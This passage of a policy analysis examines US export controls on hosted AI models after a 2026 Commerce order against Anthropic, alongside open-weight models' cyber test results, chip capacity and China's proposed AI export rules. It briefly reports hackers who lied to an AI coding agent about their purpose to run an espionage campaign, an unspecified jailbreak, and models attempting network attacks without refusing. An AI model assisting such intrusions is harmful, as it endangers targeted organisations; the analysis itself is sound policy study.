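Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to a copy of it. In distillation, someone trains another model on a model's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to the source code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good legal comparison, although Anthropic's complaints suggest that distillation is a more practical way to copy a product than reverse engineering usually is. Because distillation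 takes so many queries, it would justify a limit on bulk use more easily than a ban on a lawyer asking a single question.

Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. An essay in Just Security gives code for a missile guidance system and schematics for a radar component as examples. The theory fits the cyber case fairly well, since BIS already restricts technology for developing intrusion software.

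To rely on this theory, though, Lutnick would have had to name the controlled items, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not. The theory also supports restricting certain answers rather than the whole model. Rozenshtein thinks the government could use it to justify a complete ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

### The Remote Access Security Act

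Congress may settle the question. On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items, issue licences for it and punish violations, as it does for exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress.

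Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the House vote as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The vote is fairly weak evidence, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency arguably already has, and a House vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018. But their reading does agree with BIS's own earlier advisory opinions.

The bill's supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports closing that gap but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The House version also covers software and technology, so BIS might be able to use it for hosted models. Its test, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, is whether use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.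 An official could meet that test for almost any leading model without naming an actor or a route.

### From a few intelligence services to every foreigner

Even if hosted access is an export, Lutnick still needed legal authority over the people he was restricting, and section 744.22 concerns only the military intelligence services of a few countries. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk from those services, but questions whether that risk justifies restricting everyone who is not American.

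Lutnick could have tried to justify that step by arguing that a customer in France might pass answers to a Russian agency or sell it an account. The Biden administration reasoned similarly when it stopped chip sales to all of China, but its policy rested on the specific claim that sellers cannot tell military from civilian buyers in China. To extend that reasoning to Canada and Japan, Lutnick would have needed evidence that accounts there tend to end up with hostile intelligence services, or that Anthropic could not recognise the ones that did, and he published no such evidence.

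Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has usually sent is-informed letters about particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chipmaking equipment. Some export lawyers were less troubled by the directive, including Loveless, who finds the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She argues that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop everything first and settle the technical merits later. That defends the order's speed reasonably well, and perhaps its breadth for a few days, but she assumes that using the model is an export.

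The other power Lutnick cited, over emerging technologies, fits a worldwide restriction better because it does not depend on a list of countries, but it has a procedural weakness. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 4817*, the department may use interim controls for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, set out in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, has a standing group of departments led by the President identify the technologies, and requires that the public have a chance to comment.

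The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether his department had followed these steps and, if not, what authority it claimed for skipping them (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo). The government can reasonably answer that an interim control would be nearly useless if it had to wait for public comments. But the statute refers to technology that officials have already identified. At the time, the only control-list entry for model weights came from the diffusion rule, which BIS had told its staff not to enforce.

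Harvard Law Review also considers whether the administration could have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it covers services more clearly than the export rules do. However, Congress excluded "informational materials" from this power, and these may well include an AI model's written answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

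### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It had employees in Canada and a contract to use Fable 5, and it called the model "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow, and that the model's output counted as informational material. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web).

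Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling on Legion's claims appears to have followed. A judge usually has little left to decide once the government drops a restriction, though a plaintiff can sometimes continue if officials could easily impose it again. Legion had some basis for that argument. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Lutnick's withdrawal letter reserved the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

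### Why courts rarely test the reason

Even if the order had stayed in force, Legion would have struggled to get a judge to examine the danger. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the agency's own record. The U.S. Code section titled *Administrative procedure* exempts almost everything done under ECRA from that Act's rules on public comment and court review.

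The exemption is old. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under an earlier export statute as "final and unreviewable". The National Academies found that exporters under that statute could get a review far more easily once the government tried to punish them, because they were then entitled to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Anthropic might have got a hearing the same way, by ignoring the letter and waiting for the government to penalise it, but this was an unattractive option because the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks earlier.

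Courts can still hear a claim that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, but such claims seldom succeed. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, brought one after Commerce put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, arguing that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the judge in Legion's case, refused to suspend the listing. The company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the court required it to show an extreme error, well beyond a debatable reading of the statute.

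A judge in Legion's case could therefore have asked whether a prompt is an export, but probably not whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious. This gives government lawyers a reason to say less about the threat. A detailed account might show that the threat falls outside the power an official has cited, while omitting the account would do almost no harm to their case in court.

Ordinary judicial review requires officials to assemble their reasons for someone outside the agency to read, though judges may still defer to them. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, the government had to produce the record behind its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Yet in September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington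 held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

### Encryption code as speech

Free speech claims can proceed despite the exemption, because Congress cannot excuse an agency from obeying the Constitution. Two people who wanted to publish encryption programs made such claims in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the licence rule was a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication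 would harm national security, they had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never happened, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials told him that he could export the code without a licence in a printed book, but not in electronic form. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government has more room to regulate code than a newspaper because a computer can run it. The government would still have to show that the harm was real rather than conjectural, and that the restriction would reduce it directly and materially.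 The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

The Junger standard requires more proof than ECRA does on two parts of a threat model, the harm itself and whether the control would reduce it. If the Junger standard applied to model weights, the government could no longer rely on the statement that an item "could" be dangerous.

### Are weights speech?

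Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the First Amendment protection given to source code should not generally extend to weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. People don't write weights line by line or learn ideas by reading them.

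An essay on Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity because of what developers make them from and how, and so have a claim to the strongest protection as "pure speech". The essay concedes that this is contestable. One difficulty is that a machine for producing expression is not always expression itself. For example, the United States restricts exports of some thermal cameras, although people can make films with them.

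Another Lawfare essay defends restrictions on models with hazardous capabilities by arguing that they regulate what weights do, not what they express. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code. They seem more likely to uphold a rule about cyber attacks than to strike it down, but that depends on whether the government can say which dangerous thing the weights do. An official who restricts a model because a rival country should not have such good technology has a weaker claim to be regulating a particular function.

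How specifically the government must describe the risk thus depends partly on how a court classifies weights. If weights are not speech, a very general reason will probably do. If they are like Junger's source code, the government needs evidence that the harm exists and that the restriction would likely reduce it. If they are pure speech, strict scrutiny would apply, and the government would have to show that no narrower restriction could achieve the same purpose.

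In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for an answer. When officials license speech, courts have generally required clear standards, a short deadline, and quick court review in which the government has to justify a refusal. The judges in Bernstein's case found all three lacking.

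Such protections would be useful even if weights were not speech, because they would restore some of the scrutiny that ECRA removes. They would be awkward to apply, because testing a model can take weeks and some evidence may be secret, though judges already read classified documents in private in other cases. A licensing system with a deadline would at least have suited the June dispute better than an order that lasted "until further notice".

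### Published software

BIS's own rules protect open-weight models more directly. Under section 734.7 of the regulations, software is "published" if its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, and published software is generally outside BIS's authority. Once a developer has posted weights for anyone to download, BIS cannot require a licence to send the same file to Brazil. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

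The exclusion is a regulation, so BIS could narrow it. It has done so before, by keeping some published encryption software under its authority unless the publisher meets extra conditions. A similar exception for powerful models would bring the free speech question into court, because the government would be stopping people from publishing. Without that exception, a company that received a letter like Anthropic's might be able to escape its restrictions by publishing the model's weights, the outcome officials would least want if they were right about the danger.

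The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for Fable because the model was widely available. This is doubtful, since the company had distributed only Fable's answers, not its weights, and did not serve customers in China. But the argument still raises a problem for the government, because Fable had answered prompts from hundreds of millions of people before Lutnick wrote his letter. Either those answers had already released the model to all of them, or Anthropic was not exporting the model to them by answering their prompts.

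### What a firmer rule would state

Mayer Brown suggests a published entry under the temporary code 0Y521, which would fix several of these defects. BIS used the code for geospatial software in 2020. The Defense and State departments must agree to an entry, so BIS could not act alone as it did with the June letter. The licence requirement applies to every destination except Canada, which removes the mismatch with a rule about a few intelligence services. An entry also covers every company whose product fits the description. For instance, BIS might list the weights of any unpublished model that, with its safeguards off, takes over a stated share of the computers in a named test. OpenAI and Anthropic could then check their models against the same threshold.

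Urgency is only a small obstacle to writing an entry. ECRA does not require BIS to wait for public comments, and the geospatial control took effect on the day it was published. A sound technical description would take longer to write than a letter, but BIS could send the letter first and replace it with an entry within weeks.

Sending a prompt to a hosted model would not count as an export under the new code. BIS would need the Remote Access Security Act, or a similar law, to restrict hosted access. Alternatively, it could restrict particular outputs and identify the listed item that each one helps someone build or use. Such a rule might cover working exploits for unpatched flaws but still let a Canadian lawyer summarise contracts with a hosted model.

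BIS would not have to say more about the harm either. It gave almost no account of the danger when it listed the geospatial software, and ECRA would protect a similarly thin explanation for AI models from most challenges. For a rule to survive a free speech claim as well, BIS would need to identify who is likely to misuse the model and how, give evidence that the harm is real, and explain why a licence requirement would reduce it when other models are available. The rule would also need a deadline for decisions and a way to contest a refusal.

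In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models and gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models", according to Spencer Fane. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that the government had still not published the resulting framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

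## Rival open-weight models and what a control can still prevent

A licence requirement can be lawful and still prevent very little, because an attacker who loses access to one model may be able to use another. Anthropic argued this in June 2026, saying that other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws that Fable did. On 16 July Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights. A week later the British and American testing institutes reported how well it could hack.

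### Testing Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit in stages, from crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks and scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 earned its whole score from partial progress and never reached the last stage, which the best closed models often did.

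The other test is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading closed models. Kimi K3 finished only one attempt in ten, but an attacker can try many networks.

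The institutes called the results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only some of their usual tests and based the model's overall rating on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end. Any of these models would probably do worse against a well-run company's network.

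Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the closed models ran without theirs. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the full gap between the models is relevant to a rule that protects weights. The comparison is less useful for a rule on hosted access, because hosted models block much of this work. A hacker might even prefer Kimi K3, which is weaker but does not refuse.

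### Months behind

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure the gap in months. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open-weight model with a closed model that did about equally well, then counts the months between their release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar estimate from October 2026, based on its own index of cyber tests. In May, Epoch AI had also estimated the lag in general ability.

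| Measured by | Open-weight models | Type of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (estimate of October 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

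The estimates agree fairly well, but they are all based on past data. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

Epoch AI's October figure may already be out of date, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent.

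Moonshot deserves some credit for this, since no American rule could have required it. But the small drop suggests that most of the model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Moonshot published the weights in November, and anyone who has them can try to train the missing material back in.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

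The lag can be checked against the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the targets included technology, financial and chemical companies as well as government agencies. The hackers built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and stepped in at only a few decision points, but they had to check its output because it contained exaggerated and sometimes made-up findings.

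If a US licence requirement had cut this group off from every American model in September 2025, when Anthropic discovered the campaign, the group could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 by June 2026. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after the discovery, so it was newer than any model the hackers had used. If the simulation is a good guide, the licence requirement would have delayed them by about nine months at most.

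It might not have delayed them at all, since people who lied to the model about their purpose could also have lied to Anthropic about their nationality. It could also have made them harder to catch, because a group that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers leaves no records with a provider.

Cost would not have been much of an obstacle either. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. One such attempt on each of thirty similar networks would cost about $1,380 with GLM-5.2.

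### What six months can buy

When an open-weight equivalent is on the way, a control on a closed model buys time. The most it can buy is:

time gained = lag − time already passed since the closed model's release

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the Commerce Department restricted it three days later. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, one with similar cyber ability would appear between early December 2026 and early January 2027. The order could therefore have limited access to that level of ability for about half a year if it had stayed in force, but it lasted eighteen days, about a tenth of that time.

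The harm avoided also depends on how many attackers the control really shuts out, and on how much more damage they would have done with the better model:

harm avoided = months gained × share of attackers shut out × extra harm per month

If foreign groups could use the closed model to carry out ten extra serious intrusions a month, a control that stopped half of those intrusions for six months would prevent 30. These numbers are invented, because officials published no such estimates for the June order.

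A delay can be more valuable than this sum suggests if defenders use the time to remove the danger. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. For example, a browser company that gets the better model first can find its browser's worst flaws, fix them and send the update to most users within weeks, before an open-weight model catches up.

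Patching can also help attackers. In an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, the repaired code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The more flaws defenders repair during their head start, the more clues they give to attackers who already have an open-weight model. A licence rule for closed models does not address this, but browser companies could shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

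Six months of extra time is much less useful for equipment that its owners rarely update, such as the machines in hospitals and factories. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Extra time also doesn't help much with default passwords and other familiar weaknesses, which organisations could have fixed years ago.

For espionage, the value of a delay depends on how long the secret matters. A government's position in next month's trade talks may be worthless to a spy after six months, but the design of a submarine will still be valuable in ten years. A delay also does little about a weapons programme that takes a decade, unless the government delays each new model, which a permanent rule could do. Rivals would still improve under such a rule, but they would be working with last year's tools, which could matter a good deal in a short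 war or a crisis.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for a temporary control. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones. People can't be patched like software, and developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer than six months. If a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, a short delay would prevent some attacks during those months but leave the world almost as exposed afterwards.

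### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

China is much further behind in chips than in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite pictures, because a building can only run as many chips as it can keep cool. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three of these seemed to be running. Based on Huawei's estimated chip sales, those three probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

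A 910C has about three quarters of the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the Horinger site's capacity equals about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the biggest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the share to about 5.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

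The national figures are no better for Huawei than those for the one pair of buildings. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, in large part because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more. After that, Huawei's main problem will increasingly be the speed of each chip, because it can't get the machines to make more advanced ones.

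Nvidia was ahead before the controls began, so they can't account for Nvidia's whole lead. But the memory and machinery restrictions seem to be holding back Chinese chip production. No one has shown a similar effect from a control on models.

There is some evidence on the other side. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that Z.ai has finished building a site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If Z.ai filled the site with hardware as efficient as Horinger's, the site would have almost six times Horinger's capacity. In November, however, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Either they missed Z.ai's site or most of it was still empty.

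Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power available to them this way at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's computing power. It also exceeds the combined computing power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, which is about 690,000 H100-equivalents on Cottier and Bye's figures.

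Direct sales could have a similar effect. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by November would equal almost eleven Horingers if they were all H200s and all arrived.

Chip controls would not stop a group of hackers from running an open-weight model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, and ten H200s have enough memory to hold them. A spy agency can get ten chips under almost any export control, and Chinese companies have already received tens of thousands. The controls are better suited to slowing the training of new models and limiting how many copies of them a country can run at once.

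### Distillation and the length of the lag

The companies trail by only about half a year, which is surprising given how little domestic computing power they have. Rented chips and better algorithms partly explain why the gap is so small. American officials also blame distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. Because the new model learns from finished solutions, its developer avoids some of the costly trial and error that produced them.

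On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses Washington of a double standard for defending American companies that train on the world's writing but objecting when Chinese companies train on American models' answers.

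Reuters reported in November that people disagree about how much distillation has helped (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

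This disagreement matters for the delay calculation, which treats the lag as fixed. If the American official is right, Chinese open-weight models depend partly on access to American ones, and cutting off that access would lengthen the lag. BIS's foreign availability tests do not allow for this possibility because they take the foreign product as given. If distillation is a minor factor, the same restriction would inconvenience many customers and add perhaps a few weeks to the lag.

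The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on hacking tests. If closed models refuse most requests for attacks, there would be few answers to copy. That would also fit with K3 lagging further behind on cyber tasks than in general ability. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking only three months later, so either Moonshot found another way to teach those skills or the explanation was wrong.

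Even if distillation is the main cause, a licence requirement for foreign users is a clumsy remedy, because developers who collect answers against a provider's terms already have a reason to hide who they are. Providers could catch more of them by looking for accounts that send an implausible number of questions.

### Choosing the right point

The evidence on chips supports Khawam's view that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, at least for training. A few companies supply high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced chipmaking machines, and providers that rent out large numbers of chips can see who pays for them. The weights of a closed model are another chokepoint, as long as nobody has stolen or published them. Once the weights are public, licensing can no longer restrict who gets them, and the US government's 2024 report on open weights warned that evidence of danger might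 arrive too late.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. But they think denying access can't stop such capabilities from spreading. They say the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls, and that the controls may have contributed by forcing Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods. They also argue that the June order advertised Chinese models to the world. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that users anywhere could download and run themselves.

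They are probably right about models that have already been matched. They are less convincing about chips, because a narrowing gap between models does not show how narrow the gap would have been if China had been able to buy any chip it wanted. The June order also cannot have caused GLM-5.2, because Z.ai must have trained the model before the order.

The evidence on customers is more worrying for Washington. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of use in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before the order, and low prices probably explain much of it. Still, a government that could lose access to a model overnight has good reason to want an open-weight model, because it can keep a copy and run it itself.

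Uren (2026) takes a similar view of cyber security in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a warning in June, which he reads as an admission that nobody can reserve these abilities for well-meaning users any longer. The tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest that this conclusion was premature for the most difficult attacks, but the advice to prepare was sound.

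Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned about the allies, whose businesses and government users had no contractual remedy when they lost Fable and Mythos. The two argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the US has now shown it can withdraw that access within days. They do not think the danger is immediate but expect it to grow as models improve.

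Most allies can't end their dependence on Washington by building their own leading models. The cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, share resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. They warn that this reserve, though useful, carries political risk. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that relies on them reduces some of its dependence on Washington but takes on a different risk.

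A control that shuts out allies along with the Russian intelligence service also wastes part of the delay it creates. If defenders have six months to find and repair flaws, a hospital in France needs the better model during those months just as much as one in Ohio. Washington could avoid this by licensing vetted defenders in allied countries from the first day, instead of starting with American ones two weeks later, as Lutnick did in June.

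## The Chinese and American rules of October and November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, China and the United States wrote new AI export rules with different targets. China proposed requiring licences to transfer the weights and designs of its strongest models, but would let foreigners keep using the models online. The United States began requiring licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and deleted its unenforced control on model weights.

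### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue has a list of technologies whose export China bans entirely and a much longer list of those whose export it restricts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates the catalogue.

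The proposed bans include:

- large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law
- high-performance agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work
- AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code

The ministries put AI-assisted discovery of software flaws on the restricted list instead. The distinction is sensible because defenders also need to find flaws. The drafters of the 2013 entry on intrusion software made no such distinction. A researcher who writes an attack program to prove that a flaw is real might still worry about the ban.

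The public could comment until 15 November. The technical thresholds have no legal force until the ministries formally revise the catalogue, but a duty to register has applied since 16 October. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce if:

- it is transferring ownership abroad, for example by selling a patent
- it is licensing the technology for use abroad
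- the technology's owner or controller is changing to a foreign party
- the ministry has notified it that it must register

The company must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. The rule also covers deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October. It is a lighter interim measure than the letter BIS sent Anthropic in June, because it gives officials information about a transfer without requiring a licence. But the ministry's power to add cases by notice is open-ended.

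### The technical tests

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article by Rong Zhihui in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the tests in the announcement's annex. The main tests for restricted AI technologies are as follows.

| Technology | The restriction would apply if |
|---|---|
| Large models | Training took at least 10^26 operations, or the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable |
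| Planning agents | The agent splits a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in the split and 90 percent success on the steps |
| Teams of agents | At least 60 agents work together, take no more than twice as long as one agent, and reach 85 percent consistency |
| Tool-using agents | The agent can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeeds 90 percent of the time when combining three or more |
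| Real-time agents | The system makes decisions 20 steps deep or runs 10 agents at once, controls at least 10 units with a delay of 200 milliseconds or less, and beats 90 percent of people on standard game tests |
| Computing clusters | The technology is for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips and meets further conditions |

Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would also need a licence. The restrictions on chip design apply to 14-nanometre and newer manufacturing processes, and so cover most of what China's leading designers do. Companies could still sell finished chips abroad.

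The figure of 10^26 is the one BIS used in its 2025 rule on model weights. The parameter test covers some models that the compute test would miss, because many leading models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25

This is less than a fifth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence. According to Rong, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but meets the ranking test.

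Unlike a fixed number, the ranking test adjusts as models improve. An old model drops out of the top ten once ten better ones have come out, though it stays restricted if it meets either of the other tests. But a company could also gain or lose a place because someone changed a benchmark, so it may be hard to know in advance whether a model will need a licence. The Chinese ministry has promised to keep the whole catalogue up to date by removing technologies that are no longer advanced, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

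The agent tests measure what a system can do, as Gupta and Reddie wanted, but most of them measure general competence rather than danger. The rules would restrict a travel-booking agent that chooses correctly among 200 airline and hotel services, but might not restrict an agent that breaks into networks with only a dozen tools, unless the ban on malicious code covers it. The real-time test is closer to a military task, since an army could use a system that does well on it to direct a swarm of drones. But Rong expects the test to also affect technology from the game companies NetEase and Tencent, whose programs play strategy games better than nearly all professionals.

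### What foreigners could still use

The ministry's spokesperson said that a business activity counts as an export if it moves restricted technology out of China. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, a foreign customer could use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without a licence, and could run a lightweight version on a phone or laptop. The report adds that a Chinese company would need a licence to install the full model on a customer's servers in Dubai, but that the licence would be automatic if the company used its own servers there.

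This is a clearer answer on hosted access than Anthropic had from BIS in June.

The proposal excludes technology already in the public domain, so Kimi K3's published weights remain free to copy. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that a company that wants to open-source a restricted model in the future could get an automatic licence. The ministry says such licences would be issued almost as soon as companies apply.

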